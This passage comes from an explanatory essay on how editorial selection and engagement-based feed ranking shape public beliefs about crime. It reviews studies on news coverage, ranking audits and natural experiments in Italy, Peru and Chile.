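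This turns out to mean that the probability of a report should rise with a measure of how surprising the number is. Armona and colleagues use one called the continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ ω])² dx

Here ω is the actual number, F(x) is the probability the viewer gave to the number being x or lower, and 1[x ≥ ω] is 1 when x is at least ω and 0 otherwise. For a viewer who was certain of a single figure, the score is the distance between that figure and the true one. If the city has 950 crimes this year, a viewer who was certain of 950 gets a score of 0, and one who was certain of 1,050 gets a score of 100.

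Armona and colleagues compared this rule with evening news coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC between 1968 and 2013, using the years with suitable data for each topic. The rule predicted coverage of the stock market, unemployment, rain and military deaths fairly well. It also explained some apparent bias. The networks were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen, which looks like a preference for bad news. After the researchers controlled for surprise, the difference shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The networks also covered American deaths in Iraq 10 percentage points more often than those in Afghanistan, but this gap vanished once the researchers accounted for how unpredictable the number of deaths was in each war.

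Emir Kamenica, one of the researchers, explained the unemployment result in a Chicago Booth video. Unemployment tends to rise quickly and fall slowly, so a rise is more often a surprise. Any problem that worsens suddenly and improves gradually will produce the same imbalance, and even an editor with no preference for bad news would report the deterioration more than the recovery. Lopsided coverage is therefore weaker evidence that editors are biased. The networks may still have been biased, since the remaining difference of 2.4 points is nearly half the original one, and Armona and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out.

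### Whether surprise helps a misinformed reader

The theory implies that editors should report even slow trends when their readers are wrong about them. A 5% fall in crime isn't news to readers who already expect it, and leaving it out does no harm, but it is a considerable surprise to readers who expect a 5% rise. Armona and colleagues note that their solution still holds when the editor knows what viewers expect and thinks they are mistaken. By this standard, the 18% fall in murders in 2025 was very newsworthy for the many Americans who thought crime was going up.

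However, the evidence from television doesn't show that editors behave this way. Armona and colleagues estimated what viewers expected with statistical models fitted to data on the topics themselves, such as past unemployment rates. The networks' choices therefore look sensible for viewers who know the history of each series. Their model also assumes that viewers learn the true number after making their decision, so mistakes don't build up from one period to the next. That assumption doesn't fit people who have believed for twenty years that crime is rising.

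Even for them, the surprise rule would delay news of a slow decline by years rather than decades. A resident who still expects 83 crimes a month would hardly be surprised by 79 after one year. After five years the true number would be about 64. That shortfall is roughly twice what chance would normally produce, so a benevolent editor who knew what the resident believed would have good reason to report the figure.

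An earlier draft by Armona and colleagues describes two conditions under which an outlet that seeks only revenue would choose the same stories as a benevolent one. Its income must depend on the size of its audience, and people must be more likely to visit the more its reports improve their decisions. Engagement-based ranking meets the first condition reasonably well but probably fails the second, at least for crime, because people may click on a story about a distant murder without having any decision to make about it.

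In Nimark and Pitschner's theory, readers learn from what a newspaper leaves out, whereas Armona and colleagues mostly assume that viewers learn nothing from omissions. Armona and colleagues show that this assumption makes little difference when reports on a topic are rare, because people would then expect to see no report whatever had happened. Reports on any one topic are usually rare in a feed that could show thousands of items, so a user who sees no murder reported there today learns very little about whether there was one.

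### When accurate reports mislead

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about selecting unusual events. They simulate a reader who wants to know how large or severe some kind of event, such as a hurricane season, usually is. The true values follow a bell curve. Journalists report values accurately, but only those far enough from what society regards as normal. The reader combines the reports by the correct rules of probability but assumes that they are a fair sample, so this reader's λ is 1.

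Suppose society regards 0 as normal, the true average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and journalists report only values above 1.5 or below −1.5. They will report high values about seven times as often as low ones, and the reported values will average about 1.5. After a thousand accurate reports, the reader will believe that the average is about three times its true size and that the values vary more than they do. Further reports selected in the same way won't correct these beliefs.

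If society's idea of normal were correct, the high and low extremes would balance and the reader would get the average right. The error therefore starts with a mistaken belief about what is normal, which selective reporting then exaggerates. Mohseni and colleagues point out that this can become a vicious circle, because a public with distorted beliefs may also misjudge which events are remarkable enough to report.

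Confirmation bias makes the outcome worse. When the simulated readers tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe, those who start on opposite sides of the normal point settle near opposite extremes. Readers who start in the middle can go either way, depending on which reports they see first. There are no reports of moderate events to draw them back. Giving equal space to both sides doesn't solve this, since readers on each side ignore the other half of the coverage.

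These simulations show what selection could do to a certain kind of reader, but not how many such readers there are. Enke's results suggest that many people would behave like these simulated readers. Mohseni and colleagues also give their readers a fixed assumption that the values follow a bell curve, whereas a real person might notice that they never hear about an ordinary hurricane season.

Reporting surprises corrects a mistaken public in the model by Armona and colleagues but misleads it further in the model by Mohseni and colleagues, because the models differ in what a report contains. In the first, a report gives the number the viewer wants to know. In the second, each report describes one event, and the reader has to infer from many reports what events are generally like. For example, an editor who reports the year's murder rate when it is surprising will tend to correct people's beliefs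 about how common murder is, but reporting individual murders because they are surprising may distort those beliefs.

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that a journalist who reports an extreme event should also describe the wider range of events it belongs to. They generally favour coverage that matches the true distribution, though they accept that a badly misinformed public might sometimes benefit from exaggeration in the opposite direction. Journalists can add this context even if they reject proportional coverage. A newspaper can report the murder, leave out the thefts, and add a sentence on how many murders there were this year and ten years ago.

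So a feed is better judged by whether people who use it end up with more accurate beliefs about crime than they would have had without it, not just by how proportional or surprising its coverage is. A feed in which a third of the crimes are murders does not necessarily mislead anyone, and finding out whether it does requires measuring beliefs as well as counting stories.

### What a reader would have to know

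To avoid being misled by selection, a reader who relies on individual stories needs to know how the chance of seeing an event varies across the things they want to compare, but not the absolute size of that chance. In the city example, the feed shows the resident 2% of crimes in the first year and 5% in the last, but they only need to know that any one crime has become two and a half times as likely to reach them. If an outlet never reports some type of event, the reader has no stories to correct, and can learn about that type only by knowing the outlet's policy well enough to interpret the absence of stories.

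The reader also needs many stories to correct for the selection accurately. Even if the resident knows both percentages and the feed picks crimes at random, they would estimate 1,000 crimes from 20 stories, give or take about 220, and 600 crimes from 30 stories, give or take about 110. About one time in twenty, a resident who corrected perfectly would still conclude that crime had risen. The reader must also think of the selection rule when forming a belief, and the Bonn experiment showed that many people who know the rule don't.

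A newspaper's regular readers may learn over the years which kinds of events it tends to cover. This is harder for feed users, because their chance of seeing a crime story depends on their own past clicks and on weights that the platform can change overnight. Two neighbours can have very different values of s(e) for the same burglary, and neither can look theirs up. They can still look up f(e), and if they know how many burglaries the city had this year and ten years ago, they don't have to infer the trend from stories.

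## What do editors and ranking algorithms select?

Readers can't look up the probability s(e) that an event reaches them, but researchers can estimate parts of it. For a murder to reach somebody through a feed, a publisher has to report it, somebody has to post the report, a ranking system has to place the post near the top, and the user has to read it. The overall probability is the product of four others, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

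s(e) = P(published) × P(posted) × P(ranked high) × P(read)

If newspapers are ten times as likely to report a murder as a burglary, and a ranking system doubles that advantage, the murder becomes twenty times as likely as the burglary to reach the reader. Researchers have mostly studied reporting and ranking separately. Their baselines also differ (deaths, arrests, a chronological feed), so nobody can simply multiply their results.

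### Causes of death in the news

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, Our World in Data, 2025) compares deaths from 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, with the number of articles mentioning each cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Coverage of accidents was close to proportional, with 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of the newspaper's articles.

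The ratio for terrorism is so large mainly because terrorism caused only 16 of the 2.35 million deaths. It received about 12% of the newspaper's coverage of the 15 causes. If terrorists had killed 32 people and the newspaper had run the same articles, the ratio would have been half as large.

Acisu (2025) explains how articles were counted in a methods document with the same title. An article counted toward a cause of death if it used the keywords for that cause more than once, which excluded passing mentions. This rule often cut the number of articles by half or more. It excluded many articles that mentioned cancer or stroke because obituaries name a cause of death without discussing it.

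The keywords don't match the deaths exactly. Those for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "killing", so the count includes nonfatal attacks and possibly war reports. The terrorism count includes attacks abroad in 2023, the year Hamas attacked Israel, but the 16 deaths all happened in the United States. Both mismatches inflate the ratios, but they can't plausibly explain the whole skew for homicide. About 98% of the homicide articles would have to be irrelevant for the rest to match homicide's share of deaths. Counting articles also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item, and it doesn't measure how many people read either.

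The three outlets covered causes of death in similar proportions despite their different politics. Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often and the New York Times mentioned terrorism somewhat more often, but these differences were small compared with the gap between how often the outlets mentioned a cause and how many people it killed. Acisu found much the same pattern across more than 200 national news sources, though local news could differ. So if Republicans and Democrats disagree about crime because of the news they follow, it is more likely because of how their outlets present crime than how often they mention it.

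### Whether coverage follows the trend

As the city example showed, beliefs about a trend depend on whether coverage rises and falls with the number of deaths. Calvin Isch tested whether coverage did so, using monthly figures for 14 risks between 1999 and 2020. The data included 823,406 articles from major American outlets, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*.

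Isch's *Death in the news* found that changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in news coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease trended similarly to deaths from it, but coverage of cancer had no visible connection with cancer deaths.

The 2% figure may make editors look less responsive to slow trends than they are. Deaths from most causes change little from month to month, while a single notorious killing can change coverage a lot. An outlet's coverage could therefore track a ten-year decline in deaths reasonably well and still show almost no relationship to deaths in monthly data.

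The measured size of the skew depends heavily on the method. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, so a homicide received about 100 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Our World in Data's figures for the New York Times imply a ratio of more than 400. The two studies used different outlets, years and keywords. Both found a very large skew, but neither estimate is precise enough to detect a small change in it.

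Editors favoured dramatic risks before ranked feeds existed. *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (Bomlitz and Brezis, 2008) found that SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports. Smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans, received far fewer.

Undramatic causes of death can also attract coverage. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, grouped deaths by underlying causes such as tobacco and firearms. They found practically no correlation (−0.02) between how many people a cause killed and how much attention it received. Poor diet received the most attention, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms. Tobacco received the least, though it caused nearly 16% of deaths in 2017.

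For each risk, Isch also examined what roughly 100 articles said about prevention. Articles on homicide and other sensational risks often discussed laws and policies, while those on chronic diseases concentrated on steps individuals could take, such as exercising or losing weight. This difference could affect which problems readers want the government to solve, even if it doesn't change how common they think those problems are.

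### Police departments as publishers

On social media, police departments can publish crime news without an editor. In *Police agencies on Facebook overreport on Black suspects*, Grunwald, Nyarko and Rappaport (2022) compared posts by American law enforcement agencies with arrest records. They collected 11 million posts from about 14,000 pages between 2010 and 2019, and used machine learning to find roughly 100,000 that gave the race of a suspect or an arrested person. Their main analysis used the nearly 70,000 that concerned serious crimes.

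Black suspects appeared in 32% of the posts that police published on Facebook but made up 20% of the people arrested, a gap of 12 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI's *How Social Media Shapes Our Perceptions About Crime* (2023). The researchers estimated a larger gap in the posts that users saw, where Black suspects' share was 25 percentage points above their share of local arrests, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Police Facebook posts disproportionately highlight crimes involving Black suspects, study finds*. Black people made up 18% of local arrests on average, so the estimate implies that they were the suspects in about 43% of the posts that users saw.

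The study does not show that Facebook's algorithm caused the difference between 12 and 25 points, because the researchers could not observe who saw which post. They assumed that people see posts from agencies up to 300 miles away, and that the chance of seeing a post from a given distance is the same everywhere in the country. Under this assumption, a resident of a mostly white county would see many posts from distant cities, and would be "overexposed" relative to local arrests even if every department's posts matched its own arrest records.

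Arrests are also an imperfect baseline, because they depend on whom the police choose to pursue as well as on who commits crimes. The researchers don't identify the cause of the disparity, which could be racial animus, unconscious bias or something neutral. Their study is still one of the few to compare crime posts on social media with official records. It concerns beliefs about who commits crime, and it can't show whether the posts make crime seem to be rising.

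### How much readers prefer bad news

Editors and police departments may publish dramatic stories partly because people want to read them. The website Upworthy ran thousands of tests that help measure this demand. It showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same story, chosen at random, and recorded how many visitors clicked on each. A difference in clicks must therefore come from the headline.

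In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these tests. After filtering, they analysed 12,448, with more than 205 million headline views, and used a dictionary to count positive and negative words. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

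The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%. Out of 100,000 people who see a headline, about 1,390 would normally click, and one more negative word would add about 32 clicks. An effect this small can still matter to a publisher who tests every headline and keeps the version with the most clicks. Headline length had a larger effect than negativity, and Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

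The randomisation was faulty in part of the archive. Matias (2024), who helped publish the data, found possible problems in 22% of the tests, probably because a web cache showed many consecutive visitors the same headline. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

The tests measured the effect of wording, so they can't show how much more people like to read about a murder than about a fall in the murder rate. That difference could be much larger than 2.3%. A headline's appeal also depends on the headlines around it. In *Testing the Effects of Relative Newsworthiness on News Selection* (Kim and Lu, 2026), participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen headlines and picked the story they most wanted to read. They tended to choose headlines that others had rated as more newsworthy than the alternatives. A report on falling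 crime may therefore do well when there is little other news and badly beside a report of a recent murder, and a feed with thousands of candidates will rarely lack a more newsworthy story.

After editors choose what to publish, users choose which articles to post. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* states its main finding in its title. Bad news can therefore make up a larger share of the posts on a social network than of the articles newspapers published, even before an algorithm ranks the posts.

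### What Twitter's algorithm added

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with what the same user would otherwise have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose for each user. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

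The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
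| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one, compared with 50% if the feeds did not differ. For both anxiety and partisanship, the figure is about 59%. These differences are moderate, and a user who switched between the feeds would find plenty of calm tweets in both.

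Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets they had for each user by what that user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

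The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only about two weeks. The comparison also probably understates ranking's total effect on what people saw, because the algorithm had already influenced which accounts they followed and perhaps what those accounts posted.

### How a few active users can steer a ranking

Even a system with no preference for extreme posts can promote them if the people who share most have extreme views. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) explains how this could happen.

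In their model, users want to learn some number, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial views are scattered around the true value in a bell curve, as are the values in the news items. Users click on an item, read it, and may then "highlight" it, meaning that they like or share it. They highlight only items close to their own view (within half a standard deviation), and users far from the middle of opinion are more likely to highlight anything at all. In the simplest version, the probability that a user is the highlighting type is

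p = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the user's view and the middle. The probability is zero in the exact middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η (eta), which the platform sets. The most popular items go to the top, where they get more clicks. The table applies these rules to three items, on the assumption that every user is equally likely to click on each.

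| Item's distance from the truth | Clicks that lead to a highlight | Popularity per click, η = 0 | Popularity per click, η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 1.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 8.2% | 1 | 9.2 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.6% | 1 | 1.6 |

When the platform gives highlights no weight, the accurate item does as well per click as any other. At a weight of 100, the moderately wrong item earns almost four times as much per click as the accurate one. The most extreme item gains little because hardly anyone agrees with it. Raising the weight, η, also increases total engagement, so the platform has a reason to raise it.

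The model assumes that users are right on average, but for most of the past two decades Americans were wrong on average about crime trends. If most people wrongly think that crime is rising, an accurate report that it fell also differs from average opinion. The small group who believe the report might share it eagerly, and the ranking could then boost it as much as an exaggerated report of a crime wave. So the model gives good reason to expect popular posts to be further from average opinion, but not necessarily further from the truth.

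Germano and colleagues also examine what happened after Facebook began giving more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and particularly Facebook, for political information became more likely than others to report extreme political positions. This is consistent with the model, but the surveys didn't record which posts people saw.

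### What a high position is worth

Ranking can influence what people learn only if they pay more attention to the top of a feed. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant saw screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's page of popular content and chose up to three that they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different positions.

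Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%. The top position received 628 picks, while the bottom five averaged about 411 each, roughly a third fewer. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced their choices. The displayed numbers of upvotes and comments made no detectable difference.

A post's position also had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. A ranking system can therefore draw more attention to a report of a murder without making the report more convincing, and the extra attention is enough to mislead readers who don't account for how posts are selected.

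People's interests mattered at least as much as position. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds of picking it by 40%, and regularly visiting the Reddit community it came from roughly doubled them. But participants had all ten posts in front of them and two minutes to choose. On a real feed, many users stop scrolling before they reach most of the posts, so a high position probably gives a post a much greater advantage over a very low one than it did in this experiment.

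### How much ranking adds to the editors' skew

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how a ranking algorithm treats posts about crime, risk or statistics specifically. The earlier audits that Li and Gao list measured political, emotional, toxic, divisive or unreliable content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises Twitter's own experiment on about two million users, which compared the reach of left-leaning and right-leaning politicians and news sources. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had 1,120 AI agents browse X. They found that X amplified toxic, polarising and political posts, but did not report on crime separately.

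Posts about murder are often angry or anxious, so, judging by the Twitter audit, engagement-based ranking probably favours them over tables of crime figures, though we can't estimate from the audit how strongly. Many angry tweets are about football or a politician's remarks, and if the algorithm mostly promotes those, crime stories could rank lower.

Platforms also decide how much news to show. Between 2021 and 2024, changes to Facebook's ranking made news less visible (*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025). As a result, users may have seen fewer crime stories from news outlets, even if crime made up a larger share of the remaining news.

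Suppose an audit did find a strong effect, with ranking making a homicide story twice as likely as a heart disease story to reach a user. By Isch's count, editors already give a homicide about 100 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease, and ranking would raise that to about 200 times. In either case, a reader who ignored selection would be badly wrong about what kills people. Ranking therefore probably adds little to the distortion that editors have already created in beliefs about how common things are.

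The same doubling could matter much more for beliefs about trends. If murders fell by half while a reader moved from newspapers to a ranked feed, and the feed made each murder twice as likely to reach them, they would see as many murders as before. But once they had switched completely, the feed would hide further declines only if it kept making each murder more likely to reach them.

Ranking may also influence what editors publish. Robertson and colleagues note that other publishers learned from Upworthy's methods, and an outlet that depends on feeds for readers has a reason to publish what the feeds promote. An audit that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one would miss this effect, because stories chosen or written to suit the ranking would appear in both. Researchers would need to track crime records, published stories and feed contents together over many years to detect it.

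## Does crime coverage change what people believe about crime?

Researchers have argued for half a century about whether crime stories change people's minds, which can't be settled by counting the stories that reach them. The debate began with television.

In the 1970s George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television slowly lead people to see the real world as television portrays it. American television showed far more violence than most viewers ever encountered. In surveys, Gerbner's team found that heavy viewers tended to rate their chances of being caught up in violence higher than light viewers did. Heavy viewers were also more likely to say that other people can't be trusted, and Gerbner described them as living in a "mean world".

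The theory covered drama as well as news, and it predicted effects that would build up over many years, so a short experiment could hardly test it. Researchers had to rely on surveys, and critics soon found problems with those. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald reported that people in Toronto who watched more television were more afraid of crime, but that the overall relationship disappeared once they accounted for how much crime each neighbourhood had.

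An invented town shows how this can happen. It has a safe district and a dangerous one, each with 1,000 residents. In the safe district, 10% of people are afraid of crime, compared with 40% in the dangerous one, regardless of how much television they watch. But 60% of people in the dangerous district are heavy viewers, perhaps because they stay in at night, compared with 20% in the safe one. Across the whole town, 260 of the 800 heavy viewers are afraid (about 33%), compared with 240 of the 1,200 light viewers (20%). Television appears to make people afraid, but the gap exists only because heavy viewers are more likely to live in the dangerous district.

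The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalyzed national survey data that Gerbner's team had used. Most of the relationship disappeared when he controlled for several characteristics of the viewers at once. People who never watched television were also often more fearful than light viewers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gerbner's team argued in 1980 that television affects some groups more than others, and that it especially affects people whose surroundings resemble the violence on screen, an effect they called resonance. Resonance made the theory harder to refute, but it suggests that crime victims should react more strongly to crime stories than other people do, and later researchers could test that.

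### Four possible effects

Crime coverage could change how much crime people think there is, whether they think it is rising, how much they fear for their own safety, or how high they rank crime among political priorities. One of these can change without the others, since somebody who knows that murder is falling can still consider it the most urgent problem. Gallup's yearly question about crime measures only whether people think crime is rising or falling, so a study of fear or priorities can't directly explain its results.

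### People who follow crime news worry more

*Americans' Experiences With Local Crime News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,146 American adults from January 2024. Among people who often got news about local crime, 33% were extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 19% of those who sometimes got such news and 10% of those who rarely or never did.

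The gap is large, but it could have several causes. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* points out that people who already worry about crime may follow news about it more closely. Real crime could also increase both worry and coverage, as in the invented town. For example, 48% of Black Americans saw news of local violent crime at least weekly, compared with 28% of white Americans, and Black Americans also express more concern about violent crime. Both differences may partly reflect how much violence there is where people live.

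Worry is not in itself a misperception either, though the survey offers slight evidence that heavy consumers of crime news don't allow for how journalists select it. Among people who prefer to get local news from television, 46% often get crime news, more than in any other group, but only 9% think local outlets exaggerate the amount of crime. Among those who prefer social media, 22% think so. But the television viewers may be right about their own local stations.

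About 77% of Americans are at least somewhat interested in broader patterns of local crime, beyond individual stories, but only 23% of those interested say it is easy to keep up with these patterns.

Neighbourhood apps such as Nextdoor and Citizen show people reports of nearby crime. In *Crime in your area* (2023), University of Houston psychologist Adam Fetterman asked 799 people in two studies whether they used such apps and how much crime they thought there was where they lived. Users perceived more crime than non-users did. The difference remained after Fetterman controlled for actual crime rates, according to the university's *Study Finds Neighborhood Apps Increase Perceptions of Crime Rates*.

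Controlling for crime rates deals with only part of the problem. An official rate usually covers a whole town or police district, where some streets are far more dangerous than others. A person whose neighbour has just been burgled has good reason both to install the app and to think there is a lot of crime nearby. Fetterman suggests that constant notifications make crimes easier to recall and so seem more common (the availability heuristic). This is plausible, but comparing users with non-users can't show it. Government Technology's *Study* quotes Fetterman as saying that app use "led to" more biased perceptions, which is a stronger claim than the research design supports. To test for that effect, researchers would have to give the app to some residents at random and later compare their beliefs with everyone else's.

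### Italy's switch to digital television

*News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) uses Italy's move from analogue to digital television, which changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Regions made the switch on different dates between 2008 and 2012, in an order that depended on the transmission infrastructure of the 1950s.

Before the switch, most Italian viewing went to six channels, three of them public and three owned by Silvio Berlusconi, who was prime minister for much of the period. On average, these channels broadcast about twice as many crime stories as La7, the one independent national channel. The switch gave households more than 50 new free channels, and about 95% of the viewing on the new channels went to those that showed no news. Mastrorocco and Minale estimate that the switch reduced the average viewer's exposure by about eight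 crime stories a month, or 12%.

In a yearly national survey, Italians could choose up to three priority problems for the country from a list, and 57% chose crime. Mastrorocco and Minale compared changes in this share between regions that had switched to digital television and regions that had not yet switched. The switch lowered the share choosing crime by 4.6 percentage points among people aged 50 to 65 and by 5.2 points among those over 65. Younger people's answers hardly changed at first, and in the main estimate for adults of all ages, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

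Older Italians watched more television and used other sources less. The effect grew by about 1.5 points for every extra half hour of daily viewing, and it was larger among people who didn't use the internet or listen to the radio. For adults of all ages, it was close to zero in the first five months, about 2 points in the rest of the first year and about 4 points after that. Regions that were about to switch showed no sign of a fall, and the switch made no detectable difference to the crime rate. These checks make it hard to explain the result by reverse causation or by real local crime.

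These results do not show that the crime stories were responsible. Five of the six channels leaned towards Berlusconi's coalition while it governed, and the coalition had campaigned on security in 2008. Viewers who switched to films and game shows therefore saw less political messaging as well as less crime coverage. The survey also limited people to three problems, so crime could drop off someone's list because another problem had become more urgent. Most of the other problems were named slightly more often, although only the increase for the health service was statistically significant.

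The survey also asked households to rate the risk of crime in their own area on a four-point scale. These ratings began to fall after the switch, but the fall became statistically significant only after two years. Mastrorocco and Minale suggest that people judge their own area more by what they see for themselves. In Davis Vanguard's *Fewer Americans View Crime as Serious Issue, Poll Finds* (2025), Lydia Saad of Gallup similarly explains why Americans take a gloomier view of national crime than of local crime.

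After the switch, concern about crime also followed each region's rate of violent and drug crime more closely, which is the study's best sign that people's views became more realistic. The switch may also have had political effects. In the 25 provinces with suitable data, spending on police equipment fell after the switch, and the centre-right's share of the vote fell by 8.8 points where the switch came between the elections of 2009 and 2010. But leaving Berlusconi's channels could have changed people's votes in many ways unrelated to crime.

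### Larger crime stories in Peru

*I Read the News Today, oh Boy* (Velásquez, Medina and colleagues, 2020) looked at much shorter-term changes in coverage. It used about 240,000 crime stories from the Peruvian press between 2013 and 2017. Software sorted these into bad news, such as a robbery, and good news, such as the break-up of a gang, and identified the province where each crime took place. The researchers looked for months when newspapers gave each story from a province more space than usual, controlling for the number of stories and violent deaths there.

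In a government survey, about 80% of urban Peruvians said they thought they could become victims of at least one of 14 crimes in the next 12 months, though only a little over 20% had been victims in the past year. In months when bad-news stories were about a quarter larger than usual (about 53 square centimetres), the share who said yes was 1.4 percentage points higher.

Unusually large good-news stories lowered the share by 1.1 points, but they had grown in size by more than twice as much as the bad-news stories. Per square centimetre, bad news therefore had almost three times the effect of good news. The effect of bad news appeared in all six versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.5 to 2.3 points. The effect of good news disappeared in the stricter versions.

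The main weakness of this design is that editors don't choose the size of a story at random. A shocking crime gets more space, and it may also frighten people who hear about it from a neighbour and never see a newspaper. Counting violent deaths only partly deals with this, because a notorious killing adds no more to the count than an obscure one.

Larger stories in one month had practically no effect on answers in the next. An effect that fades so quickly can't explain a belief that lasts for years unless new coverage keeps renewing the effect. That may have happened in Peru, where the share of people who had been victims of crime fell substantially between 2013 and 2017, while the share who expected to become victims stayed about the same. The number of crime stories per publication roughly doubled over those years. Readers who don't consider how outlets select stories would miss a fall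 in crime under these conditions. However, Velásquez and colleagues measured the effect of larger stories, not of a greater number of stories, so they have not shown that the extra stories kept people's expectations high.

### Immigration and worry in Chile

Chile's foreign-born population more than doubled in a decade. In *Immigration, Crime, and Crime (Mis)Perceptions*, Ajzenman, Dominguez and Undurraga (2021) studied how this increase affected crime and beliefs about crime. Because they studied the effect of immigration, their work offers only indirect evidence about the effects of news coverage.

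Immigrants may move to places where crime is already changing, for example because jobs are plentiful there. The researchers therefore predicted how many immigrants each of 101 municipalities would receive, using the nationalities of the immigrants living there in 2008 and later migration from the same countries to places other than Chile. For instance, if there was a surge of Peruvians moving to other countries, they would predict more arrivals in municipalities that had many Peruvians in 2008, regardless of changes in local jobs or crime.

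Ajzenman and colleagues' 2022 estimates imply that a 10% rise in a municipality's immigration rate increased the share of people naming crime as one of the two most important problems by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 36%. The share who expected to become victims rose by about 1.6 points, though this result was borderline. People also took more precautions, such as installing alarms. There was no detectable change in how many people had been victims, or in how many felt unsafe when walking alone, at home or waiting for public transport.

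Immigration had no clear effect on whether people believed crime was rising in their neighbourhood, municipality or country. All three estimates were positive, but none was statistically significant. A simpler analysis did find an increase in this belief for the municipality, but local conditions that affect both immigration and beliefs could explain that result.

Some of the new concern may have been justified. If alarms and neighbourhood patrols prevented crimes, the number of victims could have stayed flat even though the danger had grown. Ajzenman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

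The news media may have contributed to the growing worry about crime. Concern rose significantly only in municipalities with relatively many local radio stations per person. National media also ran about 5% more crime reports in the days after a homicide when the arrested suspect was foreign. But places with more radio stations may differ in other ways, and Ajzenman and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive" in the published version. The study shows that worry about crime can grow without a detectable rise in crime, but it does not establish that the news caused that worry.

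### Which beliefs changed

The table sorts the findings by outcome. A dash means the researchers did not report how the outcome varied with coverage, app use or immigration.

| What varied | How much crime there is | Whether crime is rising | Fear for oneself | Crime as a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local crime news, United States (association only) | – | – | Higher among frequent consumers | – |
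| Neighbourhood apps, United States (association only) | Higher estimates among users | – | – | – |
| Less crime news on television, Italy | Lower rating of local risk, clear only after two years | – | – | About 5 points lower among over-50s |
| Larger bad-news stories, Peru | – | – | 1.4 points more expected to be victims, briefly | – |
| Immigration, Chile | – | No clear change | More expected to be victims, but no more felt unsafe | Higher |

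There is fairly strong evidence that coverage changes how much priority people give to crime, at least among older television viewers. There is also reasonable evidence that it briefly changes how many people expect to become victims. That expectation is part of fear for oneself, though people can expect a theft without being frightened of it. The evidence that coverage changes how much crime people think there is is weaker, and consists of the difference between app users and non-users and the slow change in how Italians rated their own areas.

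None of the three natural experiments shows that coverage changes beliefs about whether crime is rising, a question most Americans got wrong for two decades. Italy's switch could have tested this well, because viewers who don't account for how news stories are selected should conclude that crime has fallen by about 12% when they begin to see 12% fewer crime stories. Around 80% of Italians believed that crime was rising, but Mastrorocco and Minale did not estimate whether the switch changed that share.

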